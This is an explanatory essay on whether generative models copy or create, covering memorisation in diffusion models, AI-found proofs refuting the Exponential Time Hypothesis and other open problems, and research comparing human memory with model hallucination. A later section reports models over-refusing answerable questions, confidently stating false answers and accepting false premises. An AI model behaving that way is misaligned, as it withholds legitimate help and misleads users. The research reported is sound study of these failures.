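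How long a network trains also affects whether it copies its training pictures. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) trained networks on sets of 2,048 to 16,384 small photographs. The networks made new pictures at first, but with enough training they began to copy. The training time before they started copying increased in proportion to the number of photographs. Larger networks started copying sooner, although they made better pictures before then.

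Marion and Wu think this largely explains why big commercial generators rarely copy. With a huge training set, training stops long before copying would begin. It would also help explain the copies they do make, since a generator trains hundreds of times as often on a picture that appears hundreds of times in the training set as on a picture that appears once.

### What a generator learns before it copies

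Marion and Wu argue that researchers should now ask what generators learn while they aren't copying, rather than why they don't copy. A generator that produces only static isn't copying either, so the absence of copying can't explain why another generator's pictures are good. Existing theories are based on the network's limited capacity, how training proceeds or the network's design, and nobody knows how these factors interact.

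In Marion and Wu's own experiment, the networks' pictures became more like real photographs, then less, then more again, while the training error stayed low. They hadn't expected this from these theories. They suspected the networks were learning large features before small ones, but found no clear sign of this when they measured the errors at each noise level. The effect didn't appear in similar experiments on another set of photographs.

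Standard quality measures don't help much in detecting copying either. They compare a generator's pictures as a group with a group of real photographs, so a set of perfect copies can score very well. Marion and Wu found that even after a network had started to copy, its scores were nearly the same whether its pictures were compared with training photographs or new ones.

*The two clocks and the innovation window* (Wang, Finn and Liu, 2026) avoids this problem by using artificial pictures that follow a known rule. Each picture was a six-by-six grid of black and white cells, divided into groups that each had to contain an even number of black cells. The researchers could check whether a generated grid obeyed the rule and whether it was in the training set.

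With groups of three cells and 4,096 training grids, the generator learned the rule after about 10,000 training steps. It began to reproduce training grids only after several hundred thousand steps. Wang and colleagues call the period between these two points the "innovation window", because the grids the generator makes during it are both correct and new. They found the same two stages in networks built like language models and in other puzzles, including Sudoku.

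Larger groups made the rule harder and delayed learning, but had little effect on when copying began. Going from two cells to three, or from three to four, made learning take about ten times as long. With groups of nine or more, the generators never learned the rule within a million steps, and their correct grids came mostly from copying. More training data kept the window open for longer. Wang and colleagues estimated the number of steps before copying began, for *N* training grids, as:

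$$\tau_{\text{mem}} \approx 35\,N^{1.14}$$

For 4,096 grids, this is about 460,000 steps, and doubling the number of grids multiplies it by about 2.2. With groups of six, the generators failed to learn the rule from 1,024 or 2,048 grids because they started copying first, but they could learn it from larger sets.

The new grids were mostly new combinations of old groups. A group of three cells has only four valid patterns, but a grid has 12 such groups, so there are 4<sup>12</sup>, or almost 17 million, valid grids. A generator that used only those four patterns could still make grids that were nearly all new.

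Wang and colleagues found little evidence of new groups even when the groups were larger. Groups of up to 12 cells are a weak test, because there are only 2,048 valid patterns of 12 cells and the training set contained 12,288 groups, so most valid patterns had probably already appeared. Groups of 18 cells are a better test, because they have 131,072 valid patterns and the training set contained only 8,192 groups. With these larger groups, the generators produced valid new groups about as often as expected by chance.

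## Have generative models found anything that nobody knew?

Wang and colleagues' generators made correct new grids, but anyone who knew the rule could have listed those grids in advance. Finding something true that nobody knew is harder. Language models did this repeatedly in 2026 by solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

### Tests with withheld answers

One simple test of a language model's originality is to count how many of its word sequences never appear in its training text. The result depends heavily on the sequence length a researcher picks, because very short sequences are mostly old and long ones are almost bound to be new. If each token carries 2 bits of information, given the words before it, there are about 2<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup>, likely ways to continue a text for 50 tokens. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 15 trillion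 sequences of that length, so the model's next 50 tokens will almost certainly be new unless it has memorised a passage. The test also doesn't measure quality, so a rambling answer can score as well as a good one.

Testing a model on combinations withheld from its training is more informative, because its answer can be wrong. Spens and Burgess's small language model passed such a test with routes on unfamiliar maps. But the researchers already knew the rule, and the training data contained thousands of examples of it.

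Training a model only on text from before a discovery would be a stricter test, but the model would have far less to learn from, and if it succeeded, it would still be rediscovering something people already know. Open problems are a better test of current models.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In the logic problem 3-SAT, a formula consists of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. There are 2<sup>n</sup> ways to set *n* variables, so each extra variable doubles the work of trying them all.

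The fastest method known in August 2026 took far fewer steps, about 1.307<sup>n</sup>, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page that tracks the record. For 100 variables, that is about 400 billion steps instead of 10<sup>30</sup>. But 1.307<sup>n</sup> is the same as 2<sup>0.386n</sup>, so the work still grows exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that there is some number *c* above zero such that every method needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps. If they are right, researchers might keep lowering 0.386 but could never get it below *c*.

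The hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of the algorithm that OpenAI's model found. For a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses, it is:

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{\,O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The *O* omits constants. If we set the constant in the exponent to 1 and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent per variable is log log *n* divided by the square root of log *n*. This is 0.75 when *n* is 2<sup>64</sup>, 0.31 when *n* is 2<sup>1024</sup> and 0.19 when *n* is 2<sup>4096</sup>. It keeps falling towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* can hold.

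The algorithm's gain over trying every possibility grows so slowly that it has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with this running time still tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2<sup>266</sup> atoms. The discovery shows what is possible in principle, and it removes the support for many results that assumed the hypothesis, although some of those may still be true.

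According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model reached the paper's core algorithm on October 16 "with 14M output tokens and no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The algorithm also counts a formula's solutions, which is harder than finding out whether it has any. OpenAI announced its own refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on October 26, and Anthropic describes the two results as independent.

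Both companies formalised their results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should, as Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) points out. Szeider checked the formal statement in OpenAI's proof and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly slower running time that still refutes the hypothesis.

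Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof that gave up some speed for clarity. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof they call "elementary and self-contained". *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes their account of how they used AI. They say the main ideas behind the constructions were their own, but that ChatGPT was "invaluable" for exploring definitions and approaches and for turning sketches into formal arguments.

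### Matrix multiplication and the Riemann hypothesis

Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers by the method taught in school takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> operations. Since the late 1960s, mathematicians have looked for the lowest possible exponent. OpenAI released a method with an exponent of 2.25 in October 2026, and on November 24 it released a proof that no method can have a lower one. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues had often told him, with extreme confidence, that the lowest exponent was 2. A model that repeated expert opinion from its training text would have given the same wrong answer.

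The Riemann hypothesis implies that prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as if they had been chosen at random. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of a generalised version, obtained with the company's models. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the length of the Lean code as 17.4 million lines. In a comment on that post, Noah Snyder asked whether a person had proved it several months earlier, in about 2% of the pages. If so, the theorem was not historically new in Boden's sense, even if the models had never seen the earlier proof.

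### What training and search add

A plain language model learns to predict what people have written, which is of little help in finding a new proof. The systems that solve open problems add several things to the language model.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, something scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Write *π(y)* for the probability that the model produces attempt *y*, and *R(y)* for its score, which is 1 if the attempt is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training changes the model in the direction that raises the average score, *J*, fastest:

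$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

Failed attempts contribute nothing to this average, while each correct attempt increases its own probability.

This weakens the sceptic's premise that a generative model has only the parts it took from its training data. The model starts with human text, but it then also learns from text it wrote itself, after a checker has picked out what works. It can therefore learn to regularly use a method that no person wrote down. However, the model has to produce a method by chance before training can reinforce it, so reinforcement learning will probably never find an idea that the model would produce only once in a trillion attempts.

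Models trained this way also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and can go back when an approach fails. On 3-SAT puzzles, for example, DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, did far better than ordinary language models such as GPT-4o. Its written reasoning looked like a search through a tree of possibilities, with backtracking from dead ends.

With search and checking, a model can find a proof that it would be unlikely to write in one attempt. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the model picks the right next step half the time. It will get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. If a checker can test each step as the model goes, the model can retry a failed step until it succeeds. Each step then takes two tries on average, so the whole proof takes about 40.

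Real proofs are harder than this, because Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps complete the proof. A model could keep making valid but useless steps forever, so it needs a way to estimate which ones are promising.

### The generator or the whole system?

A rough calculation shows that a checker can contribute little to a discovery if it only accepts or rejects finished proofs. This weakens the objection that the model only guesses, and that the search and the checker make the discovery.

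Suppose a proof has 1,000 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 2,048. Choosing tokens at random would produce it with a probability of 2<sup>−11,000</sup>, and a million attempts would raise that by a factor of at most about 2<sup>20</sup>. Many other proofs might also be valid, but random choice would still almost certainly fail. A checker that tests only finished proofs can therefore help only if the generator already makes a correct proof far more likely than chance. Checking every step helps much more, as the 20-step example shows, so how much the generator and the checker each contribute depends on how the system searches.

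Anthropic doesn't explain in its statement how its model searched for the 3-SAT algorithm, or whether the model used Lean during the search. The model wrote 14 million tokens, enough to fill 140 novels of 100,000 tokens each, so most of them were presumably intermediate work and dead ends. It found the core algorithm without human guidance.

Failures are common too. In October OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts solving 372 open problems, but Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that its AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. That means it attempted more than 3,700. Without a reliable way to recognise the successes, mathematicians would have had to find them among thousands of confidently stated failures. Aaronson reported on November 20 that several AI results without Lean proofs had to be retracted, but no results with Lean proofs did.

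So most of the new content comes from the generator, but checking is needed to establish that it is true. The result is still a discovery, just as we say a mathematician found a proof even though she throws away most of her ideas and other people check the ones she keeps.

People also contributed to these discoveries before the models started work. Impagliazzo and Paturi had asked the question, and Anthropic's paper cites 92 earlier works, on subjects including satisfiability, tensors (matrix-like arrays) and the octonions (an eight-dimensional number system). The models found new answers to questions people had already asked, which is a different achievement from proposing a question as fruitful as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

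### Old techniques and new ones

In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, William Gasarch (2026), who writes the *Computational Complexity* blog with Fortnow, suspects that 99% of all theorems use known mathematics. If he is right, the objection that the models proved their new theorems by recombining known techniques would apply to nearly everything human mathematicians do. When OpenAI's AI resolved a problem of Paul Erdős's in May 2026, Gasarch had suggested that this might be a rare success, partly because the mathematics it needed was already known. He gives up that idea in the later piece.

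Some of the autumn's proofs do seem to rely on an old technique. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture by Leslie Valiant, known as VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid like the determinant but without the minus signs. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes both proofs, from a first look, as a "highly nontrivial" kind of compression followed by diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book".

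Diagonalisation makes something new from old parts. Given any list of endless strings of 0s and 1s, you can build a new string whose first digit is the opposite of the first string's first digit, whose second digit is the opposite of the second string's second digit, and so on. The new string differs from every string on the list in at least one place, so it can't be on the list, even though the list determines all its digits.

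The hard part of the VP ≠ VNP proofs was getting to the point where diagonalisation would work. Human researchers had built a research programme, geometric complexity theory, to attack a closely related question. According to Aaronson, neither proof uses it, and both take a more direct route.

The strongest evidence of a new technique comes from the proof of the unique games conjecture, one of the 372 results. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is very hard to find even a slightly better approximate answer than a standard method gives. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, read OpenAI's paper on the night of its release. In messages that Aaronson quotes in *Shtetl-Optimized*, she told him that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built recursively. A code here is a way of writing information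 with enough redundancy to reveal errors. She said this one was neither the long code nor the short code, two of the codes used in earlier proofs in this area.

This was her first impression of a paper she found "horribly written", and recursion is also an old idea. But an expert who knew the existing codes did not recognise this one. If the code is only a recombination, its parts are much smaller than the field's usual techniques, and by that standard most human techniques are recombinations too.

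AI can also supply the main ideas in a collaboration. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. It runs in time proportional to the network's size and without randomness. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that they then checked and simplified the result.

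Mazor and Pass's elementary refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis takes only 18 self-contained pages, which suggests that disproving the hypothesis didn't require a deep new theory. Two companies' models also found refutations independently, which suggests that existing knowledge had put the answer within reach, as often happens when two people make the same discovery at about the same time. But people had failed to find any such elementary argument in 27 years, and Mazor and Pass already knew that the hypothesis was false when they wrote theirs.

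Experts disagree about how far this will go. The largest open question in the field, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) still believes that solving it will take new techniques that AI "won't come up with on its own", but he admits that less than five years earlier he had failed to imagine that AI would soon be finding proofs itself. Aaronson wrote three weeks later that he now felt a proof was "not far".

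### The Fields medallists' objection

On September 11, 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, 25 Fields Medallists published a declaration against the way AI companies were using mathematics. Tao (2026) presents it on the group's behalf in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics. They object that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that the companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark harms mathematics.

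Solving a famous problem has been a useful proxy for new understanding because people usually had to understand the problem in a new way before they could solve it, and others could then learn from them. But a model can produce a correct proof that teaches nobody anything, at least at first. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the 372 proofs. He expects mathematicians to need years to digest the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

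Fortnow learned as a student that checking a proof is different from understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs*, Fortnow (2026) describes how his adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him a handwritten manuscript in 1985. He spent many hours on it, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition, but Fortnow had none. He didn't really understand the result until years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

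The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but some mathematicians disagreed with it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that what counts as understanding has changed before. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, spans thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks a community might similarly have to work together to interpret what an AI system produces.

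The medallists' objection is compatible with the models having found something new, since nobody knew that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false and now people do. But the objection shows that "something nobody knew" can mean either a fact or an explanation. Where people have since written shorter proofs, as they have for 3-SAT, the models' work has led to both. For the unique games conjecture, most experts had gained only the fact by the morning after the release. Aaronson (2026) argues in *The Mathocalypse* that understanding would also be useful in practice, because mathematicians who grasped the ideas in these papers could use them to do new things.

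## How far does the comparison between memory and generative models hold?

The research on memory suggests an argument that generative models can create:

1. People reconstruct memories from stored parts.
2. The same process lets them imagine things they have never experienced.
3. Generative models also build their output from learned parts.
4. So generative models can make new things too.

The evidence supports a qualified version of the claim about memory, since people reproduce some details of an event closely and reconstruct others. The claim about imagination is less secure. Nalluru and colleagues think one system handles both memory and imagination. For example, a child who has learned to infer "rainy day" from wet pavements and the patter on the window can also imagine rain tomorrow. But some patients with severe amnesia can still imagine rich scenes, so the two abilities must be at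 least partly separate.

Generative models build most of their output from learned parts, although a language model that recites *Harry Potter* is reproducing it. But "reconstruct" means something different for memory, because a person who reconstructs a party is trying to recover a particular event. An image generator that draws a party has no such event to recover.

Even if all the premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because people might also need something that models lack, such as good judgement about which combinations to keep. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis is much better evidence that models can make something new than any resemblance to the hippocampus. The analogy works better as a reply to people who think that building from learned parts rules out novelty, since they have to explain how humans manage it.

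### Storage and retrieval

A system with perfect records can also make something new if it can retrieve parts of them separately, so a memory doesn't have to be reconstructive to do this.

Suppose a system has stored two parties. One had a chocolate cake and 10 guests in a garden, and the other had a lemon cake and 20 guests in a kitchen. What it can produce depends on both how it stores them and how it retrieves them:

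| | Retrieves wholes | Retrieves parts |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact storage** | Either party, unchanged | A chocolate cake and 20 guests in the garden |
| **Lossy storage** | An average party with 15 guests | A typical cake in a typical kitchen, with any plausible number of guests |

A system that stores events exactly and retrieves each one whole can only copy them. But if it has stored two parties that differ in cake, place and number of guests, and can retrieve those details separately, it can combine them into eight parties (2³). Six of these are new, even though its records are perfect. The patch mosaics that explain small image generators work the same way, because their formula uses exact copies of the training pictures.

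Spens and Burgess had a small language model combine two fully stored routes to work out a step that appeared in neither. The system needed both the exact records and some general knowledge of how places fit together. Picking a place at random from the stored routes gave worse results, and so did asking the language model without showing it the routes.

A system that loses detail in storage and retrieves each memory whole may produce only averages. The average party, with 15 guests, is new only in that no real party had that number, and the system can't produce any other party. A decoder that fills gaps can do a little better. When Spens and Burgess's larger model rebuilt the story of Jane's first day at work from its gist, it added that she got lost, a new but fairly predictable detail.

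Lossy storage with retrieval of parts can produce much more. After training on routes, Spens and Burgess's small model could write a whole new journey from a single new place name. The researchers checked whether such journeys were possible. For example, a journey that goes west from *sz* to *eq* and then east to *zr* is impossible, because going east from *eq* should lead back to *sz*. The model could write journeys that passed this check without looking up any stored route.

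How accurately a system stores what it has learned doesn't show whether it can invent. People could still be capable of invention if the brain kept perfect records, and a model that has kept only the gist of its training data might still be unable to produce anything new.

### Likenesses

Brains and neural networks both seem to store many things in the same connections, rather than giving each its own place. Both can also complete a whole from a part. The smell of candle smoke can remind someone of a party, and a novel's opening words can lead a language model to reproduce the novel. What they produce also tends to drift towards the typical.

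This drift affects how a story ends as well as what it contains. Raykov and colleagues showed people videos that stopped before an event's natural end or ran past it. People tended to remember the unfinished events as continuing further and the overlong ones as ending sooner. Spens and Burgess found the same pattern when their language model recalled 100 stories of each kind. One story broke off while a guitarist was auditioning for a band, and in the model's version the band accepted him.

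People and language models can also be misled by the same questions. Both may answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) compare how leading questions affect witnesses and chatbots. Witnesses asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" may "remember" broken glass, and chatbots asked why vaccines cause autism may accept the false premise. They conclude that the similarity is mainly in behaviour and that the mechanisms are fundamentally different.

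### Differences

A person can remember a party after living through it once, whereas a language model usually has to train on a text many times before it can recite it. The person also experienced the party, as the causal theory requires, while a language model may have trained on thousands of descriptions of parties without experiencing any of them. De Boer and colleagues point out that newer chatbots can save facts about a user between conversations, but they store them as explicit notes rather than as part of a continuously updated model of themselves.

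Memory is also always judged by its accuracy, whereas the standard for a language model depends on the request. An invented birthday is fine in a short story about a physicist but not in a factual answer about Niels Bohr. The model may generate the birthday in the same way in both cases, so it needs some way to determine which standard applies and whether its output meets it.

### Hallucination or confabulation?

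Researchers usually call a language model's plausible but false statements "hallucinations". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside cause, and language models don't have sensory experiences. They prefer the psychiatric term "confabulation", although they admit fewer people know it.

"Confabulation" fits some of these errors well. Bernecker describes a classification that includes "momentary" confabulations, which are plausible but often false remarks patients make when a conversation calls for an answer. But patients confabulate because something has gone wrong, such as a failure to check what comes to mind or to put events in the right order. A language model makes errors without any such damage, since it produces true and false answers by the same process. In this respect, its errors are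 closer to those of healthy people who recall *needle* from a list that didn't include it.

*Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* rejects both "confabulation" and "hallucination", arguing that the first wrongly implies an agent with some attitude towards the truth and the second wrongly implies perception.

Others use "confabulation" to suggest that these errors have a good side. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) found that false replies were more story-like than true ones in three collections of dialogue. They suggest that language models confabulate because of the same ability that lets them write coherent narratives. But people wrote the replies in the largest collection, where false replies averaged 0.62 and true ones 0.52 on a 0-to-1 scale of how story-like they were. Where ChatGPT wrote the false replies, the averages were much closer, at 0.655 and 0.638.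 The link between being story-like and being coherent was also extremely weak. The results are therefore better evidence about how people embellish than about language models.

Even researchers who agree on the word "confabulation" mean nearly opposite things by it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines a confabulation as a wrong answer that depends on chance. For example, a language model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for questions that a model confidently gets wrong however researchers phrase them. If any rewording or change of settings brings out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after the question about Moses. By their definition, the sotorasib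 error is a semantic illusion.

Kim and colleagues' distinction between confabulations and semantic illusions resembles the one between a lost memory and a memory that a person can't reach with a particular cue. It has a similar weakness, because an untried wording could still succeed where the others failed. In their tests, the labels became fairly stable after about ten rewordings. Existing methods for correcting errors worked much better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, as we would expect if the information was present in semantic illusions and missing or out of reach in confabulations.

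A model's correct guess is harder to notice than a false answer. Bernecker mentions a patient who has lost access to the facts of his own life but happens to give his correct age. A language model could likewise guess somebody's birthday correctly, and if we tested only accuracy, we would count this as knowledge. We could adapt Bernecker's test for human memory by asking whether the model would have given a different date if its training text had contained a different date.

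### Can models tell what they know from what they invent?

One way to find out is to let a model decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for admitting ignorance. It also reports a hallucination rate, the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

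On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, answering 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score was 46, so it got about 22% wrong and declined or got partly right the other 10%. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get fully right, was therefore 22/32, or about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which implies that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

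So a model can be good at recalling facts but poor at recognising when it can't, or the reverse. But a low hallucination rate may partly reflect general caution. In *Know2Guess* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Gemini 4 Carbon's 59% shows it wasn't refusing everything, but it may have declined some questions it would have got right.

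The wording of a question matters too. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked older models about concepts that don't exist. The models hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. They could often tell that a concept was made up, but a question that assumed it existed led them to describe it anyway.

A model's internal activity can contain information that its answers leave out. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a language model trained on classical Chinese. The model's perplexity was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones, meaning that it predicted the invented ones much less well. Yet it expressed more doubt about questions it could answer than about those it couldn't, because expressions of doubt in classical Chinese are often a stylistic convention. Kim and colleagues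 also found that a model's internal signals revealed confabulations better than its words did.

According to the study of classical Chinese, creativity and hallucination are mathematically indistinguishable unless something outside the model checks the output. That may be true of how the model picks its next token. But the difference in perplexity shows that a model can contain some information about which events are real, and further training might train it to use that information.

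### Whose words were they?

Reality monitoring is how people tell what they perceived from what they imagined. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a psychological test of this ability for six open-weight models, using words from DRM lists. For half the word pairs, the model received both words and repeated the second. For the other half, it received only the first and made up the second. It then had to say where the second word had come from.

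When asked straight away, the models always recognised their own words. When asked after 10 or 20 pairs, they correctly identified 76.3% of the supplied words but only 38.5% of their own. Guessing would make these two figures add up to 100 on average, even for a model that always answered "supplied", so the models' total of about 115 was only slightly better than chance. Telling them whether each answer was right brought both figures to about 57%, which removed the bias but did not raise the total.

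Llama 3.3 70B did much better than the other models. People also tend to mistake imagined words for ones they saw, but they do clearly better than chance in similar tasks. Related words make people more likely to think they heard a word they only thought of, whereas they helped the models copy the supplied words correctly.

Other experiments suggest that models can recognise their own writing in a less direct way. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave models either their own reply to a question or another model's reply to the same question. Models trained as assistants predicted what came next with more certainty when the reply was their own. This effect grew with model size and was absent in models trained only to predict text. The assistants could also report when someone else had written the start of their reply.

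Language models may judge whether they meant to say something partly by checking the words against their own earlier activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put an unexpected word into a Claude model's reply. Such models usually disown the inserted word, but the researchers could get the model to accept it as intended by adding the internal pattern for that word to the model's activity before the word appeared. A person might judge whether she meant to say something in a similar way, and she could be fooled in the same way if somebody could plant the intention.

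However, even if a model recognised its own words, that wouldn't show whether they were true, because it writes both the birthdays it has learned and the ones it makes up.

### Notes and long contexts

A language model can use information it never trained on if that information is in its context, the text it is currently processing. Many systems also keep an external store of documents or past conversations and copy relevant passages into the context. This removes one difference from human memory, because the model can repeat the details of an event it has encountered only once. A store can also record where each entry came from, so the model can cite a source.

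But having a record doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. In Ranjan and colleagues' delayed test, the words and their origins were in the same conversation, so the models should have been able to look them up, though some early pairs may have dropped out because the researchers left the context length limit at its default. A model can also embellish an accurate record, as people do.

In *knowledge and memory*, Sloan compares a context to a pad of notes that you find when you wake up in a hotel room and don't remember writing. You might trust the notes, but you would lack the connected experiences that normally help you judge what you know and when to guess.

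An AI agent's notes may be records of what it did, which makes them better candidates for memories than anything in its training text. If the agent reads them as a stranger would, it is relearning its past, as a woman might from an old diary. Martin and Deutscher's imaginary creatures with metal boxes suggest that an external store could become part of a machine's memory if it directly shaped the machine's output, without the machine having to consult it.
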